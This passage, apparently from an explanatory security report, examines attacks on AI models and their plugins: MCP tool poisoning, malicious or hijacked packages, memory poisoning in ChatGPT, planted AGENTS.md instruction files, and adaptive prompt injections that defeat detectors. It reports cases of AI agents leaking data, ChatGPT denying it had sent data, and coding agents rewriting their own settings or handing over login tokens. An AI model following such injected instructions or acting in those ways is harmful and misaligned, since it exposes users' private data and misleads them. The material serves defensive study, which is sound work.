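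Huang and colleagues instead tested finished products, using four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients in November 2025. The first attack, closely based on Invariant Labs' addition tool, was designed to read private files. The others were designed to record every tool call the user made, display a link with a misleading label, and download and run a script. They rated a result "safe" if the client prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

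| Client | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, at the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

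Huang and colleagues summarise this as a success rate between 0% for Claude Desktop and 100% for Cursor. These figures sound more precise than the data allow, because the study gives one verdict for each combination of client and attack, not a rate over repeated attempts. Four other clients also had no "unsafe" result, and Claude Desktop had one "partial". A client vulnerable to half of all such attacks would still avoid a full failure in four independent ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

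Some verdicts also need qualification. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed" to, so this result is weaker evidence of a hidden attack than the file-reading test. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found such links couldn't be created.

The study argues that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, because clients with the same model gave different results. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did differ in the file-reading test. But Cursor, which failed most clearly, ran with several models, so the study can't separate the effect of its software from the effect of the models. Much of Claude Desktop's protection came from the model's refusals, and the client itself did not check tool descriptions.

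The researchers also scored the severity of 57 possible threats to MCP systems. Tool poisoning received 46.5 out of 50, based on the damage it could do, how easily an attacker could repeat, carry out and discover it, and how many users it could affect. They acknowledge that the scores are their own subjective judgements.

Invariant Labs had published the file-reading attack, with screenshots from Cursor, in April 2025. The Cursor result comes from a small sample, but it shows that a close copy still worked there seven months later.

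## What can go wrong in the plugin software itself?

A user can lose data even when the model chooses the right tool, generates the right inputs and ignores every hidden instruction, because the tool call goes to a program that somebody else wrote. That program may steal the data it receives, contain a bug, or have far more access than it needs.

### What local and remote servers can reach

Many MCP servers are packages that run on the user's own computer. The host typically downloads one from a public library such as npm, where programmers publish JavaScript code, and starts it when needed. Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design* that such a server runs under the user's identity and inherits access to their files.

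Suppose Lina installs a local server that converts currencies. Its one tool needs only an amount and two currency names. But the server runs with her user account's permissions, so unless she runs it in a sandbox, it can open her contracts directly from the disk. The scopes and approval requests described earlier don't prevent this, because they control only calls made through the assistant.

The currency converter can often read Lina's credentials too. Setup guides commonly tell users to put each server's API key in a plain-text configuration file. Infosecurity Magazine points out that every local tool can read that file, including other tools' keys. The converter could therefore take the key to Lina's company drive. Keeping keys in the operating system's encrypted credential store is safer.

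The same applies to plugins for Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a plugin runs with the user's permissions even if the user loads it for a single session to try it out.

A remote server runs on its operator's computers and normally can't open files on Lina's laptop. But it can read everything the assistant sends it, and it may hold access tokens for the services it connects to.

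| | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Usually any file the user can open | Data in tool calls and in the accounts it connects to |
| Who can call it | Normally only programs on the same computer | Anyone on the internet, unless it checks who is calling |
| When its code changes | When the user or an automatic update installs a new version | Whenever the operator changes it |

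### How an approved tool turned hostile

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 a developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let assistants send email through Postmark. The security company Koi found that 15 versions worked as expected. But version 1.0.16 contained one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

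The model generated a correct call, with the right recipient, and the server added the copy afterwards. An approval request would have shown only the right recipient. A token that allows a program to send mail also allows it to send a copy.

The package was also an imitation. According to Koi, the developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name. Postmark says it was not involved and had never published its MCP server on npm. Users had reason to trust the package because it carried a familiar company name and its earlier versions were harmless.

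Nobody knows how many people it affected. Koi, which sells software that detects such changes, counted 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls its figures a guess. ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so the weekly rate can't have stayed at 1,500 for long. One organisation may also download a package many times.

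Researchers call it a rug pull when a provider alters a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025), which proposes OAuth-based protection for tool definitions, explains that a typical client remembers its approval by the tool's name and doesn't check the full definition again before each call. Checking again would catch a rewritten description, but it would probably have missed the postmark-mcp change, because the only new thing Koi found was the line of code behind the tool.

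### What pinning and signing can prevent

With version pinning, the user's configuration names one exact version and the installer refuses any other. A stricter form also records a hash of the package, so a file altered under the same version number fails the check. Pinning postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would have kept out the backdoor added in 1.0.16, but pinning would not have protected anyone who first installed the package at 1.0.16.

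Pinning also delays repairs, so the right default isn't obvious. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* says Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not from the community marketplace.

A publisher can sign a package with a private key, which lets the client check that the package came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. If Postmark had signed its own server and clients had required that signature, they would have rejected the imitation. But a signature from the imitation's developer on version 1.0.16 would still have been valid, because he published that version himself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that most MCP tool configurations have no signature.

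Both methods check only the package. Many local servers pass requests on to an online service, which can change while the package stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical inputs to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools responded differently, although every server still reported its original version number. Such a change may be harmless, for instance if a service has updated its data. *ProbeID* also tests a safeguard that checks a tool's behaviour before the agent may use it. In a simulated rug pull, the safeguard reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

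A remote server can move to another company's computers without the user noticing. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers list their servers. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but a client can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover. He recommends that the registry require fresh consent after such a move, and that clients meanwhile record each server's host and warn the user if it changes.

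The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to find out when a tool's description changed. It does record each server's description, package and address, and about half of the 8,900 servers changed at least one of these between versions. The median delay before the first change was less than a day. Many of those early edits are probably corrections developers made soon after publishing, but an employer's review of the first version may be out of date within a day.

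### Three mistakes by legitimate developers

mcp-remote is a small program that lets assistants which support only local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw in it, CVE-2025-6514, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. During the OAuth login, mcp-remote took the login page's address from the server and handed it to the operating system without first checking that it was an ordinary web address. A malicious server could exploit this to run commands on the user's computer, which a remote server normally can't touch.

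The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog's researchers gained full control over the commands on Windows and more limited control on macOS and Linux. The attack worked only if the user connected to a malicious or hijacked server, or used an unencrypted connection that the attacker could alter. Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face had published guides that used mcp-remote, so developers who followed their instructions could be exposed. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw, but a team that had pinned 0.1.15 would have remained vulnerable until someone changed the pin.

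A remote server that handles many companies' data has to check on every request which company's records it may return. Asana, which makes project management software, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that users might be able to see other organisations' data, possibly including tasks, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected.

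That number describes possible exposure, because Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server. UpGuard (2025) found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's data. Asana corrected the code, kept the server offline until 17 June and made customers reconnect manually. Lyons of The Register noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. Customers could only have limited what the connected user could see, since the fault was on Asana's side and pinning a version or running a sandbox would not have prevented the exposure.

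The third case concerned the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which translate website names into numerical addresses. A lookup sends the requested name to outside computers, so data can be sent out as part of the name.

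In Check Point's demonstration, a user gave laboratory results to a custom GPT that posed as a doctor. The GPT sent the patient's identity and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. No approval request appeared, and when the user asked, ChatGPT denied that it had sent the data anywhere. The same channel let the researchers run commands inside the sandbox. The attack required a victim to paste in a malicious prompt or open a malicious GPT, and Check Point describes no real victims. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before Check Point published its findings.

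### How common are faulty servers?

Counts of security flaws in MCP software depend heavily on who counts them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 records from the public catalogue of software flaws and could confirm only 24 as flaws in MCP software, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. Most of the 24 were critical or high in severity.

For a much broader census, Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. His scanner searched the code for patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. It flagged 11.1% of the scanned servers for at least one high-severity problem.

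He then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 of them (56%) to be real. The share of findings that are real is the scanner's precision, and he used it to correct each result:

corrected share = flagged share × precision

The most common problem was code that could let callers use a server without logging in. The scanner flagged this in 9.57% of servers, and 30 of the 42 findings he checked were real, so the corrected share is about 6.8% (9.57% × 30/42). For flaws that let an attacker run commands, only 7 of 42 checked findings were real, which lowers the share from 1.06% to 0.18%. Across all high-severity problems, the corrected share is about 7.6%.

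Even this figure doesn't show how many servers an attacker could break into, because Kraishan didn't run any of the servers and was the only person who checked the findings. Half of the scanned servers had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so many may have few users. Stars were also a poor guide to safety, since they had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning, whereas the earlier survey of 1,899 servers found signs of it in 5.5%. The two studies used different detectors, and his patterns would miss disguised instructions. His scanner also found tool definitions in only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories he collected, so the result covers only those 4,238. Still, if blatant poisoning were anywhere near as common as 5.5%, the scanner should have found some.

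In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including code libraries and internet scans, and confirmed 640 live servers. He sent test requests to 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, such as a way to run database commands. By the time he published, 19 of the resulting security advisories were public. These findings are stronger than a pattern match because they are based on how the servers responded, although some of that evidence was indirect, such as an unusually slow reply.

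Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth. Some of them may not need it, since a server that offers only public weather data needs no login, and some servers use other kinds of credentials. Many of the servers may also have been experiments, since 41.6% of the 464 he confirmed in his third round had disappeared three days later.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) covered more code than either study, analysing 39,884 repositories. It traced whether a caller's input could reach a dangerous operation, then generated exploits to test the suspected flaws. It found servers that could run an attacker's commands or open files outside the permitted folder, two flaws that programmers have known how to prevent for decades.

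### Why skill scanners disagree

Skills are harder to check than servers because they consist largely of written instructions. An instruction to read a password file might be part of a theft in one skill but a necessary step in another. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) counted 39,287 skills in the plugin marketplaces for Claude Code by March 2026, compared with 20,280 components of all other types.

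The largest study, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), collected 238,180 different skills from three stores and GitHub. The stores' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub (which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw), 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers then checked whether the suspicious behaviour in 2,887 flagged cases fitted the purpose of the surrounding software project. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

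The 0.52% is a share of those flagged cases, not of all skills. The method can also miss malicious skills, because an attacker can write a convincing project to go with one. The postmark-mcp developer had a real name and a credible collection of projects.

Attackers do publish malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and reported 157 as malicious after observing their behaviour. A later review by Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, upheld only 95, or about one in a thousand of the skills examined. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 193, and confirmed 148 as malicious. Of the original 703, 86.3% listed another program that the user or agent had to install first, and that program was the actual malware.

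When malicious skills are this rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best one that a store uses missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Suppose a store has 100,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At those rates, the scanner would catch 95 of the malicious skills and flag about 17,800 harmless ones, so only one warning in 188 would be correct. The rates in a real store may differ, since many of the test skills were artificial.

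Scanners can also miss malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, Snyk's scanner, which Skills.sh uses, missed 2,814 of 3,944 malicious skills, though it wrongly flagged only 82 of 4,000 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues found that some scanners detected a threat but then rated it too low to block, or dismissed it in a second review.

Security scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, and all three flagged the same skill in just 0.69% of cases. The scanners looked for different things. VirusTotal, which combines dozens of antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the store judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector mostly warned about skills with risky powers, such as broad access to files. The study measures disagreement but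 can't show which scanner was right, because the store's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. The researchers also work for ClawHub's parent foundation and NVIDIA.

### What directories check, and what they can't see later

| Directory | Check before listing | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI reviews submissions | An outside company can change its server after the review |
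| Official MCP registry | None that every server must pass | The registry doesn't record changes to tool definitions |
| ClawHub | Automated scans and a verdict | The scans don't fully show what a skill does when it runs |
| Skills.sh | Scans by three outside companies | Skills stay in outside repositories, which can change hands |
| SkillsMP | No scanner | Users have to inspect each skill themselves |

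ClawHub runs the scans and generates a verdict before it adds a skill to its catalogue, but it has only proposed signing. A bad verdict doesn't necessarily keep a skill out of public view, since Koc and colleagues' snapshot of public skills included the 206 "malicious" ones. SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files without scanning any of them, according to Yang and colleagues.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) rates the combined automated and human review of the original ChatGPT plugins above any review that MCP servers or skills had to pass. Human review is easier for a small catalogue. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) counted 856 third-party connectors and 32 of OpenAI's own in ChatGPT's catalogue. OpenAI runs its own connectors on its own systems, so it controls when their code changes, but it depends on outside developers for the other 856.

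A store that only links to code has even less control over it. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could have taken over while the stores still listed their contents. These repositories affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) suggests a neutral marketplace that would apply the same checks to every published version, whichever store it came from. The marketplace would separately check everything a user has installed for dangerous combinations, like Lina's three plugins.

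Stores do act on reports. The platforms removed all 157 skills identified in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after they were disclosed. But removing a package from a store doesn't uninstall it. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm when Koi contacted him, but copies already installed could keep forwarding users' email. Users had to find and remove the package themselves, then change any passwords they had sent through it.

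## What changes when memory, accounts and tasks are shared?

An instruction hidden in a web page normally stops working when the conversation ends, because the model starts the next one with a new context. But if the assistant saves the instruction to memory, it can affect conversations weeks later. In a shared workspace, it may also affect colleagues who never saw the page, and a scheduled task can act on it when no one is monitoring the assistant.

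### Instructions that outlast a conversation

ChatGPT's memory is on by default. According to *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, ChatGPT adds a user's saved memories to OpenAI's standing instructions, and the model processes them before each response. A memory planted by an attacker therefore appears alongside instructions the model is supposed to follow.

OpenAI had tried to keep web pages from accessing users' memories. When ChatGPT opened a page, a second model, SearchGPT, read it and reported back. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, so an instruction on the page could not make it reveal them. Tenable's researchers found a way around this separation.

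1. They left an instruction in the comments under a blog post.
2. When a user asked for a summary of the post, SearchGPT read the comment and ended its answer with a new instruction, addressed to ChatGPT.
3. ChatGPT found that instruction in its own side of the conversation and followed it. It saved a memory that the user wanted every answer to include private information, in a form that would reach the attacker.
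4. Every later answer leaked data, in any conversation.

The separation had limited the data SearchGPT could read, but ChatGPT still treated SearchGPT's output as trustworthy. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of its other attacks still worked on GPT-5. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, but expected prompt injection itself to remain unsolved for some time.

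Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes two further restrictions that OpenAI had added. A chat that used connected services could not also use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address if the address came from memory. Radware found that the first restriction worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connected service.

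The researchers prepared a file that made ChatGPT store two rules when the user shared it. The first was to find an email with a particular subject before answering any message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The web addresses were in the email, so the second restriction did not stop the attack. An attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject.

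Radware told OpenAI that an improved version had a 100% success rate, but its account doesn't give the number of attempts. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December.

The researchers also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. This attack didn't have to send any data out, so tighter control of web addresses would not have prevented the harm.

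A false memory can be even harder to notice. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a travel page names a firm as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends the firm. The memory contains no command that a filter might recognise, and by then the user has no reason to think of the web page.

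Forcepoint proposes recording each memory's source and whether the user confirmed it. The assistant would also ask the user before saving a memory that contradicts an existing one. These measures would help in the travel example only if the company had already recorded its real provider, or if the user thought to check where the advice came from.

ChatGPT already offers some of this. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let Business users see which memories and past chats contributed to a personalised answer, and correct them. They can also review a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave things out, so a suspicious memory might not appear in it.

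### Planted instruction files

Coding agents keep some of their long-term instructions in ordinary text files. Codex looks for AGENTS.md in the folder where it starts, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Programmers use these files to explain, for example, how to test a project.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines but included an instruction for the agent to install malware. Unlike the ChatGPT attacks above, this was a real attempt against a customer, and Forever's software blocked the installation.

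Forever then tested the attacker's file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). It first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later Codex session, in any folder, would run the attacker's command. Deleting AGENTS.md would not undo that change.

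For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that presented a settings change as part of a company's network setup. The change actually sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The requests contained the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account.

These two rates can't be used to rank the products, because the attacks were different and Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, designed one of them. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but David (2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*) could not check this figure independently. The customers are companies, so a company may count even if only one employee does this.

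Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a website could have put it there, because browsers can save a file to Downloads without a click. David cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox displayed a notification but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, someone must also start an agent in the Downloads folder, perhaps to tidy it.

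Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That excuses the companies too easily, because they could stop their agents from trusting instruction files in Downloads, or require a person's approval whenever an agent changes its own settings. Claude Code normally asks for that approval already, which may be one reason the researchers found it harder to fool.

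Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied the same two agents in an artificial workspace. They found it difficult to make an agent overwrite its memory files by showing it untrusted content. But once a malicious instruction was in those files, it could affect the current session and later ones, so it matters a great deal who can write to the files.

Getting an agent to poison its own memory is difficult but possible. Cisco found a way to alter Claude Code's memory so that it gave insecure programming advice in every project, even after the computer restarted. Anthropic responded with a change in version 2.1.50.

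### When a team shares one account

Sharing can also give people access they shouldn't have, even without an attacker or a malicious file. In OpenAI's team tasks, for example, several people can give instructions to a task that uses one person's account.

Suppose Tomas manages Lina's sales team. He can open the salary file in the company drive, but Lina can't.

1. An administrator sets up a drive connection that uses Tomas's account, and Tomas enables it for the team.
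2. Tomas creates a task that summarises changes to the team's contracts every Monday.
3. Lina, who is allowed to edit the task, adds a line asking for the cost of each contract, including staff.
4. On Monday the task searches the drive for staff costs. The drive returns the salary file, because Tomas's account may read it.
5. Lina reads the summary and learns what her colleagues earn.

This example follows from OpenAI's description of team tasks and isn't a reported incident. Lina's line might be an innocent request or a deliberate attempt to see the salaries. The drive receives the same request either way, and that request identifies the account used but not who wrote the instruction. The task is a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file.

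In the earlier permission formula, every layer could only take something away. A shared account adds to what a person can reach:

Lina's reach = Lina's own access ∪ (Tomas's account rights ∩ granted scopes ∩ workspace and action settings)

The symbol ∪ means "in either set". If Lina can open 200 files, the shared connection can read 600, and 150 files are in both sets, she can now reach 200 + 600 − 150 = 650 files. Teammates who can only read the results can't choose which files to open, but they see whatever the task reports. If the task posts to a Slack channel, everyone in the channel sees it too.

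The most reliable way to prevent this is to connect an account created for the task, with access only to the contracts folder. If everyone who can edit the task or read its results can already open that folder, the part in brackets gives no one any new access. The drive enforces the account's limits, so they hold even if someone changes the task's instructions.

The team can also restrict who may edit the task and who receives the results. OpenAI has separate settings for sharing a plugin and granting access to an app connection, so an employer can give the team instructions without giving it access to Tomas's account. Restricting editors alone protects less, because a hidden instruction in one of the contracts could still make the task look for salaries.

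In OpenAI's Sites, each visitor approves read-only access to their own account. If an employee builds a private Site that shows drive files, a colleague who visits it sees only the files she could already open. An administrator must also approve this access for the organisation by turning on "Allow use in Sites" for each plugin, a setting that is off by default.

A Site can use Lina's access only while she is using the Site. Background tasks can't reuse that access, so the Site can't use her account to prepare a report overnight.

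Sharing a copy of a scheduled task doesn't give the recipient access to the sharer's account. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the shared link contains the instructions and schedule but no account credentials, saved memories or earlier results.

| What people share | Whose access it uses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Team task | The account connected for the team | Members may see information that their own accounts can't open |
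| Copy of a scheduled task | Each recipient's own accounts | Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies |
| Private Site with connected apps | Each visitor's own account | Background tasks can't use that access |

Asana gives its shared agents, called AI Teammates, their own access. Like a new employee, a new agent can see public tasks and projects, but someone has to add it to a private project before it can search there. It therefore doesn't get access to everything a particular user can see. Adding it to a private project still deserves some thought, because the agent may also work with people outside that project.

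OpenAI said in 2025 that connectors let ChatGPT see only what each person has permission to access, but that check applies when ChatGPT looks something up, not when it draws on shared memory. If Tomas mentions a salary in a shared project, ChatGPT may use the project's memory to include it in an answer to Lina without checking the drive's permissions.

A member could also plant false information on purpose. In MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, the attacker only sends an agent ordinary queries, worded so that the agent stores misleading records. TechRadar reports that this planted records more than 95% of the time across three models, and that the whole attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. A later study points out that the tests used idealised conditions, so the rates could be much lower in a real workspace.

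### Tasks that run when nobody is watching

A scheduled task follows the instructions its author wrote, even if the author's wishes have changed. Suppose Lina asks ChatGPT to forward new invoices to her company's accountant. In June the company hires a different accountant, but the task still names the old one. Lina's account and token are still valid, so the invoices keep going to the old accountant, who should no longer receive them.

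According to OpenAI, a task may need approval before it sends a message or changes outside data, in which case it pauses until the user reviews the action. Lina might notice the old address during that review. But if she has to approve every invoice, she may decide the task isn't worth having, or let it send messages without asking. An end date would make her reconsider the task occasionally without interrupting each run.

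Some tasks start without the user asking for them. When a person connects a bank account to ChatGPT Finances, ChatGPT may create a weekly finances update. The user can pause or delete it, but only if they notice it.

A team task may continue after the employee whose account it uses has left. OpenAI presents shared maintenance as an advantage because the task doesn't depend on one person. If Tomas resigns, his teammates can still edit the instructions, but the connection may depend on his drive account.

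If the employer closes Tomas's account, the Monday summary will probably stop, though it may continue for a while if an existing access token still works. If the employer forgets to close it, the task can keep reading everything he could read. His replacement may not know that the connection exists. An account created for the task avoids both problems, provided somebody is responsible for it.

Revoking access also doesn't remove what the assistant has already collected. If Lina moves to another department and loses access to the contracts, summaries of them may remain in her chats, in a project's memory or in Slack. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, which check for changes, can use information from previous runs. An employer that wants to end her access completely must check all of these places.

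Copies of tasks are also hard to track down. Deleting a shared link stops new people from opening it but does not remove the copies recipients have already made. OpenAI's Compliance API, which companies use to audit their workspaces, covers scheduled tasks but not shared task links or the instructions saved in them.

A task can repeat a mistake until someone checks, while a person doing the work by hand may notice it after the first or second time. Paid plans allow a recurring task to run once an hour, so an error that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday can occur 63 times before 9 a.m. on Monday. Tasks that start when an email or Slack message arrives can run up to 30 times an hour in total, or up to 1,890 times over the same 63 hours.

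Few tasks would reach that limit, and one that requires approval would stop much earlier. Still, the limits show how much damage could build up before anyone looks. A company can reduce the potential damage by asking for a notification after the first few runs, or by starting the task on a Monday morning when someone is there to check.

Event-triggered tasks can also let an attacker choose when an attack runs. The email attack in *ZombieAgent* had to wait until the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail. A task that reads each new email removes that wait, because the attacker's message starts the run. Before introducing these triggers, OpenAI fixed the flaws that Radware had reported, but an attacker who found a new one could send the message when the user was unlikely to be watching. Limiting the trigger to known senders would make this harder.

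### Information about people who never agreed

Assistants now also collect information from a user's screen and applications before the user asks for anything. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. It records interaction events in selected apps and websites, which ChatGPT and Codex can then use as context. For example, a user might ask about a document they were editing yesterday without finding it again first.

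OpenAI says the feature doesn't take screenshots or record the screen, microphone or computer's sound, and that it leaves out private browsing. On the Business plan, it is off until an administrator enables it, and each member can then opt in. It also requires ChatGPT's memory feature. Members can pause it, select which apps and sites to include, and inspect or delete items on its timeline.

The feature was not available at first in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI extended it to Business users there a week later.

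Only the employer or the person using the computer can use these controls. If Lina includes her work chat, the recorded events may also concern the people who write to her. The more of a conversation an event captures, the more it can reveal about them. A colleague who has refused Computer History on his own computer can still appear in Lina's.

Other features in the app expose other people's words more directly. For example, the Apple Messages plugin can search a user's text conversations, and the other people in them have no say in whether ChatGPT reads the messages. A Business administrator can disable the plugin.

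Appshots lets a user share the window in front of them with ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that this includes a screenshot and any text the application makes available, which can extend beyond the visible part of the window. Someone who shares a chat window to ask about the latest message might also send ChatGPT earlier messages that are scrolled out of view.

Lina can protect her colleagues by leaving their conversations out, and they can ask her to if they know she uses these features.

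## How well do the defences against injected instructions work?

Developers protect assistants from prompt injection by training the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, adding detectors that look for hostile text, and restricting what the assistant can do if it follows a hostile instruction anyway. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text that tells Lina's assistant to forward her company's salary file. A well-trained model would ignore the text, and a detector might remove the email before the model reads it. If both fail, a restriction could still stop the file from leaving the company.

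Training and detection rely on a model to recognise an attack, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until it works. A restriction applies regardless of the wording, but its usefulness depends on how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

### How often attacks succeed

Many studies of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks in office software, banking, Slack and travel booking. Each test hides an instruction in something the assistant reads. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to systems in which a main agent delegates work to other agents. They attacked each of five models 949 times, using a different combination of user task and attacker's goal each time. They did not tailor the attacks to the models.

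| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Up to 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | Almost 100% |

The last column follows from a short formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

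1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, but the true success rate of attacks against it could be as high as 0.4%, the upper end of the study's 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

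Real attempts are rarely independent. If one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed. An attacker who tries one of the other wordings 100 times fails every time.

Some of the low rates also need qualification. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the tasks without an attack, so it may have been too weak to follow many of the attackers' instructions. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and it might behave differently in an ordinary mailbox. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as general resistance. In the large-scale tests they cite, adaptive attacks succeeded at least occasionally against every frontier model tested.

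### What happens when attackers adapt

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others were against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

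One of their methods was an automated search. A language model generated variations of an injected text, and software tried them on the defended system and scored the results. The model then repeatedly generated new variations of the most successful ones. The results on AgentDojo show how much this search changes the apparent strength of a defence.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
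|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Detectors did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One successful text claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a temporary file. It looked like a routine office rule, so a detector strict enough to block it would probably block real ones too.

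The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search found one for 69% of them.

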